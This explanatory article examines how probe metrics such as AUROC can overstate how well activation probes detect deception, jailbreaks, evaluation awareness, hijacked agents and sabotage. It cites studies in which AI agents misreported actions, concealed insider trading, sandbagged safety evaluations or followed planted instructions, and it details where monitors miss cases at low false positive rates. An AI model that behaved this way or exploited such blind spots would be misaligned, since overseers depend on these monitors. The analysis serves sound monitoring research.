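# How probe evaluation metrics can overstate what interpretability has found

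## What does a probe score measure?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the numbers that a neural network computes while processing it. The property might be whether a statement is true, whether a reply is deceptive, or whether a prompt comes from a safety test or an ordinary user. Probes are used in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. They take little compute to train, and a single score summarises how well each one predicts its property. Researchers often conclude from a high score that a model "represents" the property, "knows" it, or "is aware" of it. How well the score supports these conclusions depends on what it measures.

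### Activations and probe directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token position, a vector called the activation. Each position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, so the activation at the last token of a prompt can carry information about everything before it.

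To build a probe, a researcher collects labeled examples, runs the model on them, saves the activations at one layer and fits a classifier to them. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did this for deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They presented each of 306 true facts as the assistant's words twice, once after an instruction describing the assistant as honest and once after an instruction describing it as deceptive. They cut the last five words of each fact so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. The remaining words are identical in both versions, and the probe receives only the activations at those words. Because the classifier takes one vector and a sentence has many tokens, they also had to reduce the activations to a single vector by keeping only the last token's, averaging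 them, or learning a weight for each token.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant: score = w·x + b, where x is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The weights define a direction in activation space, called the probe direction, and the score is an example's position along it. There are two common ways to find w.

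Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−score), and adjusts w and b until these probabilities match the training labels as closely as possible. It normally includes a penalty on large weights, because a classifier with thousands of weights, one for each entry of the activation, can fit a few hundred examples by accident. The difference-of-means method sets w to the mean activation of the positive examples minus the mean activation of the negative examples, which requires no fitting.

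Logistic regression and difference of means can find different directions for the same concept. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why with a simple case. Suppose that true and false statements differ along one direction, and that all statements also vary along a second direction that is unrelated to truth but not perpendicular to the first. Logistic regression classifies better by canceling the unrelated variation, which tilts its direction away from the truth direction. In the difference of means, that variation averages out, so the result stays along the truth direction. The disagreement can be large. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies models that receive conflicting instructions from a system prompt and a user. Both methods separated the two outcomes cleanly, yet the average cosine between their directions was 0.069, where 1 means identical and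 0 means perpendicular. Many directions can separate the same examples, so a good score does not single out one of them as the concept's direction.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces it to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied the same idea to image networks and compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. A layer cannot add information about the input; it can only pass on or lose what the layer before it had. Yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier, probe error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer in the paper's table. So a linear probe measures how well a weighted sum of a layer's values can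 predict a property, not how much information the layer contains about it. Even untrained layers can make a property easier to predict. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, layers with random weights reduced probe error from 8% to 2%.

### From ten scores to an AUROC

Suppose a deception probe gives five deceptive replies (the positives) the scores 9, 8, 6, 5 and 3, and five honest replies (the negatives) the scores 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0.

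Pairing each of the five positives with each of the five negatives gives 25 pairs. The positives at 9 and 8 score higher than all five negatives, those at 6 and 5 score higher than all but the 7, and the one at 3 scores higher than three. That makes 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 21 correctly ordered pairs out of 25, or 0.84. This fraction is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Multiplying all ten scores by −1 would reverse every pair and give 0.16, so a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank negatives above positives.

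A probe's score depends on which examples are paired. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) probes for whether a model's attempt at a problem will pass, and it pairs only attempts at the same problem. A probe that only tells easy problems from hard ones gains nothing from these pairs, but it could score well if attempts at different problems were pooled.

So far nothing has called any reply deceptive. For that one needs a threshold, a score above which an example counts as positive. With a threshold of 4.5, four of the five deceptive replies land above it, a true positive rate of 0.8, and so does one of the five honest replies, a false positive rate of 0.2. Other thresholds trade one rate against the other:

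| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 7.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 4.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point per threshold. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is above every score, and ends in the top right, where it is below every score. As the threshold falls, the curve steps up at each positive and right at each negative. For the ten scores, it climbs to 0.4, moves right at the honest reply that scored 7, climbs to 0.8, moves right at the one that scored 4, climbs to 1.0 and then runs along the top. The AUROC is the area under this curve. Here that area is made up of five columns, each 0.2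 wide, with heights 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, for a total of 0.84. Each column corresponds to one negative, and its height is the share of positives that score higher than that negative, so the total area equals the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher.

That sum depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 5 to all ten scores leaves the AUROC at 0.84, although a threshold left at 4.5 now labels every reply deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio chose AUROC over accuracy because logistic-regression scores centre on zero and raw projections onto a difference of means do not, so no fixed threshold means the same thing for both. Ranking is a fair basis for comparing probes, and by that standard the two methods are often close. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), the gaps between them were small in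 every style of medical writing but one, where the difference of means did better by 0.07 on average.

### Two overlapping distributions

When there are thousands of scores instead of ten, it helps to picture them as two overlapping humps on a line, one for the positives and one, at lower scores, for the negatives. Signal detection theory starts from this picture. In the encyclopedia entry *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) traces it to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that how heavy a weight feels varies at random from one lift to the next. On this view, a person who misjudges which of two similar weights is heavier does so because the lighter one felt heavier, not because they are guessing. Psychologists later extended the idea to any judgment that sorts cases into two kinds using noisy evidence. A probe score is evidence of this sort, and so is a language model's preference for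 the word "yes" over the word "no".

The theory describes performance with two numbers. The first, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the means of the two humps in units of their common spread, and so measures discriminability. The other is the criterion c, which gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the humps. When both humps are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide, a single pair of rates determines both:

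d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ [z(true positive rate) + z(false positive rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A positive c means the threshold favors negative labels, and a negative c means it favors positive ones. With the threshold at 4.5, the ten invented scores give d′ = 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and c = 0.

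Sensitivity and criterion are measured separately because accuracy mixes them. Wixted imagines two people who try to tell faces they have studied from new ones. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new, and is right 84% of the time. The other says "old" far more freely, with rates of 98% and 50%, and is right only 74% of the time. Both have a d′ of about 2, so the second person's lower accuracy comes entirely from the criterion, c, which is 0 for the first and about −1 for the second. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) works through a case in between, with rates of 93% and 31%, where d′ is again 2 and c is −0.5. The paper also recounts that in 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America reported that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. The profession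 found this disturbing until it emerged that different response biases were partly to blame.

Language models show the same pattern. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two models on a benchmark that tests whether a model calls a software tool when, and only when, it should. The models' balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on each class) were 0.65 and 0.64. One model rarely called the tool, even where it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. The models distinguished the two kinds of case about equally well, but one needed to call the tool more often and the other less often.

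AUROC and d′ are two expressions of the same overlap, as long as the humps are normal and equally wide. Draw one positive and one negative at random and subtract their scores. The difference has mean d′, in units of the common spread, and standard deviation √2, because the variances of the two draws add up. The AUROC is the chance that this difference exceeds zero:

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ, the inverse of z, gives the proportion of a normal curve below a given point. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and a d′ of 2 to 0.92. Read in the other direction, AUROCs of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 correspond to d′ values of 0.74, 1.19, 1.81 and 3.29, so near the top of the scale a small gain in AUROC stands for a large gain in separation. It is also where d′ becomes hardest to pin down, since a perfect AUROC would mean an infinite d′. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, who converts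 the AUROCs of probes and of models' own answers into d′ to put them on one scale, therefore caps the value according to the number of examples: at 3.64 for 100 pairs of statements and 4.54 for 748. For the ten invented scores the formula predicts 0.88 from the rates at threshold 4.5, against the 0.84 that comes from counting pairs. With ten examples, that is about as close as one can expect.

### Where equal spread fails

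Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal spread "particularly suspect", and it often fails in practice. In experiments where people report whether a faint stimulus is present, the evidence tends to vary more when the stimulus is present than when it is absent. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (2026) therefore urges caution with the ordinary d′.

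*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the equal-spread assumption on three language models answering factual questions, in 168,000 trials. Correct answers were the positives, and the evidence was the probability that the model gave its own answer. Under the normal model, the ROC curve plotted in z units is a straight line whose slope is the negatives' spread divided by the positives', so equal spread gives a slope of 1. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, mostly between 0.52 and 0.84, while human recognition memory typically gives about 0.80. At 0.52, the positives are almost twice as spread out as the negatives. These were answer probabilities, not probe scores, so the result may not hold for probes, but it is a reason to check for equal spread before assuming it.

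Suppose the negatives' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the positives' with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. With the threshold at 0, the true positive rate is 0.84 and the false positive rate is 0.50, so the formula gives d′ = 1. It gives 1.5 at a threshold of 1, and 2 at a threshold of 2. So d′, which is supposed to measure discriminability, doubles although the distributions stay the same. The AUROC is 0.81 throughout, because counting pairs assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions. An AUROC can therefore be reported alone when the standard deviations differ, but a d′ from a single threshold needs some evidence that they are equal.

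Saying that a probe has "high sensitivity" is ambiguous. In medicine and machine learning, "sensitivity" means the true positive rate, which anyone can raise to 1 by lowering the threshold far enough. In psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, it means d′, which doesn't change with the threshold under the equal-spread model. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that the psychological usage comes from hearing, where a tone sounds louder to a listener with more sensitive ears. Laubrock lists "sensitivity" among the "false friends" between psychology and machine learning. "Criterion" is another, since psychologists use it for the threshold and many programmers use it for the loss function that training minimises. Using "true positive rate" or "d′" instead of "sensitivity" avoids the confusion.

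### Four claims that a score may have to carry

A probe score depends on more than the model. In the notation of Belinkov's review it is a function of the probe and the labelled examples as well as of the model and its training data. Yet authors use the same number to support claims of very different strength:

1. The two sets of examples are separable: some weighted sum of the activations ranks most positives above most negatives.
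2. The activations encode the named concept, such as truth or deception, and not merely something that accompanies it in these examples.
3. The model knows more than it says.
4. The probe works as a monitor: at a fixed threshold, on the inputs it will meet in use, it catches enough positives and raises few enough false alarms.

An AUROC on examples not used to fit or choose the probe measures separability directly. The other three claims need further evidence, as results on 1,600 hotel reviews in Laubrock's study show. Half of the reviews came from actual guests and half from paid writers who had never stayed at the hotel. Probes on six models separated genuine from fake reviews with d′ between about 2.5 and 3.0, equivalent to AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, which is enough to establish separability. But a classifier that saw only word frequencies reached a d′ of 2.44, so vocabulary alone is enough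 to achieve most of the score, and the probe results don't justify saying that the models encode genuineness as such. When asked directly whether a review was genuine, the same models did poorly, with d′ between 0.00 and 0.86.

Researchers often treat separability and encoding as the same claim. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes linear decodability as the standard way of making "the model has encoded a feature" testable. This convention is harmless until researchers name the feature, since the probe may have detected something else. In another part of his study, Laubrock trained a probe to tell AI-written from human-written newspaper text and applied it to chat messages. It ranked the messages in the wrong order, so it had not learned to detect AI authorship in general. *How Language Models Choose Sides* points out that a model that sometimes obeys the system prompt and sometimes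 the user must differ internally between the two cases, so we should expect a probe to separate them. The open question is whether the probe detects more than features of the input. To show that a model encodes a named feature, an experimenter has to compare the probe with classifiers that see only the text, with probes for arbitrary labels (known as control tasks), and with its own performance on new kinds of examples.

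The claim that a model "knows more than it says" compares two measurements. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) defines both by AUROC: a model knows a fact to the degree that a linear probe can predict it from the activations, and expresses it to the degree that it can be predicted from the answer. The comparison depends a good deal on whether "the answer" means only the word the model produces or also includes the logit margin, the graded preference between "yes" and "no" behind that word. The definition also leaves open whether the model uses what the probe finds. According to Belinkov, early probing work mostly assumed that it did, but by 2017 researchers had reported mismatches between how well a probe did and how well the model did. His review also describes a later experiment in which researchers trained models on data where every example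 had the same value of some linguistic property. The property was therefore useless for the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the activations.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell test prompts from prompts in real use. They found probe directions that separated test prompts from ordinary ones with peak AUROCs above 0.70 in six models. Within a fixed pool of prompts, they then compared probe scores with a separate judge's ratings of how much suspicion of a test the model voiced. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer. A direction can therefore separate two groups of prompts but barely predict which prompts in a group will make the model remark on being tested.

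The fourth claim on the ladder does not depend on the second and third. A monitor that detects vocabulary may work well as long as the vocabulary stays the same, whatever the model knows. Probes are attractive as monitors because they need little computation. Bajwa and Poesio note that the best probes for high-stakes conversations rival monitors built from fine-tuned language models, with as little as a millionth of the computation. But a monitor runs at a single threshold, which corresponds to one point on the ROC curve, while AUROC averages over the whole curve.

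## How can a probe with a high AUROC still be a poor detector?

AUROC averages a probe's detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, weighting them equally. Someone who screens ordinary conversations can perhaps tolerate false alarms on only 1% of them, or one in a thousand. False positive rates up to 1% contribute only a hundredth of the average's weight, so a probe that caught nothing below a false positive rate of 1% and everything above it would have an AUROC of 0.99. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), a study of detectors for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), repeats an objection from earlier security research that the average includes false positive rates at which nobody would run a detector.

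Two probes with an AUROC of 0.95 can perform very differently at low false positive rates. One might score 5% of the negatives above every positive and the rest below, so it would detect no positives at any false positive rate under 5%. Another might score 90% of the positives above every negative and rank the remaining 10% randomly among the negatives, so it would detect 90% of the positives with no false positives.

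### A worked example

Under the normal model with equal spread, the AUROC does determine the whole curve. At a false positive rate f,

true positive rate = Φ(d′ + z(f))

If a probe's scores for positives and negatives are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.95 means that the two means are d′ = √2 × 1.645 ≈ 2.33 standard deviations apart. To keep false alarms to 1%, the threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the mean of the negatives. This is also the mean of the positives, so the probe misses half of them.

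How many of the alarms are true depends on the base rate as well. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 conversations are positive, a base rate of 1 in 1,000:

| False positive rate | True positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 85 | 9,990 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 75% | 75 | 4,995 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 999 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 22 | 100 | 18% |

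The last column is called precision in machine learning and positive predictive value in medicine. The quickest way to find it is to multiply the odds of a positive before the test by the true positive rate and divide by the false positive rate, which gives the odds that an alarm is true. With the threshold set at a 1% false positive rate, those odds are 1/999 × 50, or about 1 to 20.

The National Academies' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing* applies the same arithmetic to lie detection, using the equal-spread model to calculate how many innocent people a polygraph would flag for each guilty one. With an area under the curve of 0.90 and one serious security risk per 1,000 employees, a threshold that catches 80% of the risks gives 208 false alarms for each true one. The ratio falls to 70 if the threshold catches half of the risks, and to 20 if it catches a fifth. An area of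 0.90 is a generous assumption, since the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) compares results from 52 laboratory datasets with ROC curves whose areas are 0.81 and 0.91.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates detectors for AI agents that have started to follow an attacker's instructions. One detector has an AUROC of 0.879. But when attacks make up 2% of cases and the threshold is meant to catch 80% of them, it raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. On a test set that was half attacks, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of about 80%.

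### What probes catch at a 1% false positive rate

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday errands in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase, under pressure that might lead them to misreport what they had done. A language model checked each agent's report against the record of its actions. The researchers then replayed the runs through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. The probe for outright false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979 on 332 runs by Gemini agents, 37 of which contained such a claim. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, the probe caught 18.9% of those 37 runs. It caught 56.8% at 2% false positives and all of them at 5%.

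The equal-spread model predicts that the probe would catch about 71% of positives at a false positive rate of 1%. Only seven of the 37 positives scored above the threshold that 1% of neutral turns exceed. The other 30 scored between that threshold and the one that 5% exceed. The comparison with the prediction is rough because Zhang and colleagues counted false positives per turn but catches per run, and the benchmark's runs average 16 turns. Moving a positive from one of these score ranges to the other barely changes AUROC, but it determines whether a monitor limited to 1% false positives catches it.

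In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim and colleagues trained a linear probe on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts and tested it on twelve families of jailbreak. On Llama-2-7B-chat its average AUROC was 0.950, the same as in the worked example. On average, it caught 36% of attacks at a threshold set for 1% false positives and 71% at one set for 5%, compared with the 50% and 75% predicted in the worked example. These averages hide large differences between families. For one family, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request, the AUROC was 0.882, but the probe caught 0.2% of attacks at the 5% threshold and none at the 1% one.

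A probe with a middling AUROC can be expected to have a low detection rate. Bajwa and Poesio tested their five deception probes on two sets of dialogues that differed from the training data. On the two sets combined, AUROCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.72, and the probes caught between 1.8% and 7.5% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%. At that false positive rate, random guessing would catch 1%, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.7 would catch about 6% under the equal-spread model.

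Probes for high-stakes conversations illustrate what AUROC leaves out. Two of them had nearly equal AUROCs, 0.962 and 0.968, on held-out examples of the kind they were trained on, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the first caught 40% of the high-stakes prompts and the second caught 68%. In another pair, tested on real conversations, the probe with the higher AUROC (0.774 against 0.755) caught a smaller share of the high-stakes ones (5.1% against 7.3%).

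*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a more extreme example. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B read tool outputs that contained planted instructions, and probes were used to predict whether it would carry them out. Each case consisted of ten attempts. A probe on averaged activations had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts. But with a threshold set to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions at least once. It also raised no false alarms, so the threshold turned out stricter than intended.

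AUROC can also make a probe look less useful than it is. In another of Gao's experiments, on high-stakes prompts, adding activations to a text classifier raised AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.957. At thresholds set for 5% false positives, the share of positives caught rose from 38% to 64%, while the actual false positive rate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that sabotage their tasks. Probes and language-model monitors had fairly similar AUROCs, but at 1% false positives, the best probe on each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than any monitor did. In an older example from genetics, *Genetic Risk Scores and Missing Heritability in Ovarian Cancer* cites the test for BRCA1 mutations as effective despite a low AUROC. A test that flags 10% of positives and 0.1% of negatives, but cannot distinguish the remaining positives from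 the remaining negatives, has an AUROC of only 0.55.

### Which negatives set the false positive rate

A false positive rate depends on the negatives used to measure it, and easier negatives allow a lower threshold for the same rate. For example, in 2025 Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, trained deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using simple material, such as replies given under instructions to be honest or deceptive. It then tested them in more realistic settings, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The AUROCs between deceptive and honest replies were 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that gave 1% false positives on ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

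The probe caught 95% of deceptive replies at a 1% false positive rate, far more than the 56% the equal-spread model predicts from an AUROC of 0.96. The likely reason is that the two figures use different negatives. The AUROC compares deceptive replies with honest replies in the same kinds of scenario, while the 1% rate was measured on chat unrelated to deception, where the probe fired much less. The researchers took this as a sign that the probe may partly detect text about deception rather than deception itself, and its mistakes included flagging honest confessions of earlier deceit. For a monitor that mostly reads ordinary chat, 95% at 1% is a strong result and the relevant one. But it doesn't measure how many honest replies would set off the alarm in conversations where deception is plausible, and the team judged the probes promising but not yet good enough as a robust defence.

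Josh Levy raised the problem in 2024, when most work on lie detectors tested only whether they caught new kinds of lies. He built a detector from the activations of Mistral-7B, using pairs of true and false statements, and confirmed that it fired on lies the model was asked to tell and on invented answers to unanswerable questions. But it also fired on harmless replies, including short stories, correct code and some correct arithmetic. It did not fire on a sum about spending 3 of 10 dollars, but it did on the same sum in a made-up currency. Levy concluded that the detector might be responding whenever the model did something other than recall a fact. Adding fiction to the training data as an example of honesty stopped the false alarms on fiction, but not those on code and reasoning.

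Tehabsim and colleagues measured how the choice of harmless prompts affects a probe's results. They set thresholds for 5% false positives on a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. Across four models, their linear probe flagged 12% to 20% of the harmless prompts in one collection of user traffic, partly because the curated collection had also supplied some of the harmless examples the probe had learned to score low. When they set the threshold on real user prompts instead, the share of attacks caught fell from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna, and a paper could report either figure for each model as the detection rate at 5% false positives.

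A low false positive rate per turn can also become a high rate per conversation if a monitor checks every turn and raises an alarm when any turn exceeds the threshold. With a false positive rate of p per turn and n independent turns, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In Gao's example, ten turns at 5% each trigger a false alarm in 40% of harmless conversations. Turns in one conversation are rarely independent, so the real figure is usually lower, but it can't be calculated from the rate per turn alone.

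### One probe, seven numbers

Researchers who want more than AUROC have several measures to choose from. For the probe in the worked example, with its AUROC of 0.95 and equal spread, they come out as follows:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 |
| True positive rate at 5% false positives | 0.75 |
| True positive rate at 1% false positives | 0.50 |
| Partial AUROC up to 1% false positives, as an average true positive rate | 0.37 |
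| The same partial AUROC, rescaled so that chance is 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve, half of the cases positive | 0.95 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve, 1 in 1,000 cases positive | 0.13 |

The true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate is the easiest metric to interpret, because it describes the performance an operator would get. But it measures separation at only one point on the curve, so the result depends heavily on which point is chosen. *AgentDecept* could truthfully have reported that its probe catches 19%, 57% or 100% of false claims. Another of the jailbreak detectors in *Beyond AUROC*, which compares a prompt's activations with those of stored examples, caught 11% of one family of attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Someone who picks the point after seeing the curve can make such a detector look excellent or useless.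 The rate can also be unreliable because the threshold's position depends on the handful of negatives that lie above it.

Partial AUROC averages the true positive rate over a range of acceptable false positive rates, here from 0 to 1%. It is less sensitive to a jump at one point, but its value depends on the range and the scaling, so 0.37 and 0.69 can describe the same curve. Gao used it as a training target for a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request. Training for the area below 10% false positives lowered the full AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for 10%, the probe caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. Choosing between the two versions by full AUROC would have selected the worse one at that threshold. The experiment was exploratory because the test results were already known, and a version trained for 5% caught fewer refusals,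 57% instead of 72%.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against the true positive rate, also called recall. Because precision depends on the base rate, so does the area under the curve. A detector that guesses at random has an area equal to the base rate, which is 0.5 when half the test set is positive and 0.001 when one case in a thousand is. The area is therefore informative when the test set has the same share of positives as real use, or when the researcher reweights it to match. The detector of hijacked agents with an AUROC of 0.879 had an area of 0.232 when weighted to a 2% attack rate. Researchers usually build balanced datasets for probes, and on a balanced test set the area is similar to the AUROC and doesn't show how well a probe detects rare events.

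Researchers with several test sets also have to decide whether to pool the examples or average the AUROCs. Bajwa and Poesio's best probe overall had an AUROC of 0.974 on one of their two new deception sets, which has 54 examples, and 0.706 on the other, which has 742. The average is 0.84, but the pooled value is 0.722 because most of the pooled examples come from the larger set. They based their summary on the pooled value, which is the lower of the two.

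Pooling weights sets by size and also compares positives from one set with negatives from another. Suppose two sets are the same size, and every score in set A is above every score in set B. If the probe orders each set at random, but A is 90% positive and B is 10% positive, the pooled AUROC is 0.90, even though the probe has only learned to tell the sets apart. Pooling can also understate how well the probe works within each set. If both sets are half positive and the probe orders each one perfectly, the pooled AUROC is just 0.75, because every negative in A outscores every positive in B. Averaging the AUROCs of the two sets gives 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second, which correctly measures what the probe can distinguish within a set. But the average hides the mismatch in scores between sets, which would still be a problem for a monitor with a single threshold for all traffic.

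Developers who run probes on real traffic sometimes skip these curves and weight each kind of error instead. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold on separate validation data to minimise a weighted error, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks. The weights reflect what the operator cares about, but a single total can still mislead. A simple linear probe had a weighted error of only 6.2% although it missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts. Kramár and colleagues also report the error for each type of input, which reveals this failure.

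### The case for AUROC

Many researchers report AUROC for purposes other than building a working detector. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) studied how the type of lie, the layer and the kind of probe affect the detection of deception. They used AUROC as their main measure because they wanted to know how well a model's internal states separate truthful from deceptive replies, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. They acknowledge that a lie detector in real use would need a strict limit on false positives, and leave that to later work.

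One of their results supports the choice. On one set of lies, at the earlier of the two layers tested, logistic regression and the difference of means separated the replies about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.62. But at the default threshold of 0.5, logistic regression caught 96% of the lies and the difference of means caught none. These rates would have been a seriously misleading measure of what the model represents.

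*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) makes the same argument against accuracy. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On a task about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, which is chance, because it tended to answer "No" whatever the question. But its preference for "Yes" relative to "No" was usually stronger when "Yes" was the correct answer, giving an AUROC of 0.83. An earlier team had concluded from near-chance accuracy that such oracles could barely do tasks of this kind.

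This defence holds for the claim that two sets of examples are separable, because that claim does not depend on the base rate or on how harmful false alarms are.

Bajwa and Poesio go further and adopt an argument from earlier work on high-stakes conversations, that ranking is what matters in monitoring too. This is partly right, because a team with time to read 100 conversations a day can take the 100 with the highest scores without setting a threshold. But then only the top of the ranking matters. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are positive, the probe from the worked example would put about 20 of them on the day's list. Of the two probes from the beginning of this section, which both have an AUROC of 0.95, one would put none of them on the list and the other about 90.

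## How much can a small test set mislead?

An AUROC of 0.95 is an estimate, because the same probe would score somewhat differently on another sample of test examples from the same source. Many probe studies test on only a few dozen examples per class. The likely error depends mainly on the number of positives and negatives, so a reader can usually estimate it from the published AUROC and the two counts.

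### The standard error of an AUROC

If a probe detects nothing, every ordering of the scores is equally likely. Over many test sets its AUROC averages 0.5, with a standard deviation (called the standard error) of

√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₀)]

where n₁ is the number of positives and n₀ the number of negatives. With 20 per class this is 0.092. About 95% of test sets give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so a useless probe will usually score between 0.32 and 0.68. With 200 per class the standard error is 0.029, and the range shrinks to 0.44–0.56.

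For a probe with some signal, Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a more general formula. It has to allow for the fact that the n₁ × n₀ pairs behind an AUROC are not independent, because each example takes part in many of them. With A for the AUROC,

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁·n₀)}

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both score above one random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives. Without signal, both are 1/3, and the formula reduces to the first one. With signal, one can count Q₁ and Q₂ from the scores. If only the AUROC is known, one can assume that the scores follow exponential distributions, which gives Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

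For an AUROC of 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. With 20 examples per class, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.16, 0.51 and 1.35. Dividing their sum by the 400 pairs gives 0.0050, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.071. The 95% interval is therefore 0.66–0.94.

| Examples per class | Usual range of a useless probe | 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
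| 20 | 0.32–0.68 | 0.66–0.94 |
| 50 | 0.39–0.61 | 0.71–0.89 |
| 100 | 0.42–0.58 | 0.74–0.86 |
| 200 | 0.44–0.56 | 0.76–0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.47–0.53 | 0.78–0.82 |

Real scores are rarely exponential, but the shortcut can still be accurate. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares it with a calculation from the full scores on forty datasets from drug discovery. The two agreed closely, differing most on the two datasets with the fewest positives (8 and 16).

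The same paper rearranges the formula so that each class has its own term, divided by its own count. For an AUROC of 0.80, the squared standard error is roughly 0.071/n₁ + 0.027/n₀, where n₁ is the number of positives and n₀ the number of negatives. Adding negatives shrinks only the second term, so with 20 positives the standard error can't fall below 0.060. A test set with 20 deceptive replies is therefore still small, even if it has thousands of honest ones. With 20 positives and 20 negatives, the standard error is 0.071. Increasing the negatives to 2,000 reduces it to 0.060, while adding 20 positives instead reduces it to 0.056.

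Symmetric confidence intervals, which add and subtract the same margin from the estimate, become misleading when the AUROC is close to 1. For an AUROC of 0.95 with 20 examples per class, such an interval would be 0.88–1.02, although no AUROC can exceed 1. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, simulated test sets of this size with a true AUROC of about 0.9. Three common types of 95% interval contained the true value only 88% to 90% of the time. A better method computes the interval on the log-odds scale, ln[A/(1 − A)], where A is the AUROC, and converts the ends back. Its intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time in the simulations, and it gives 0.81–0.99 for the example above.

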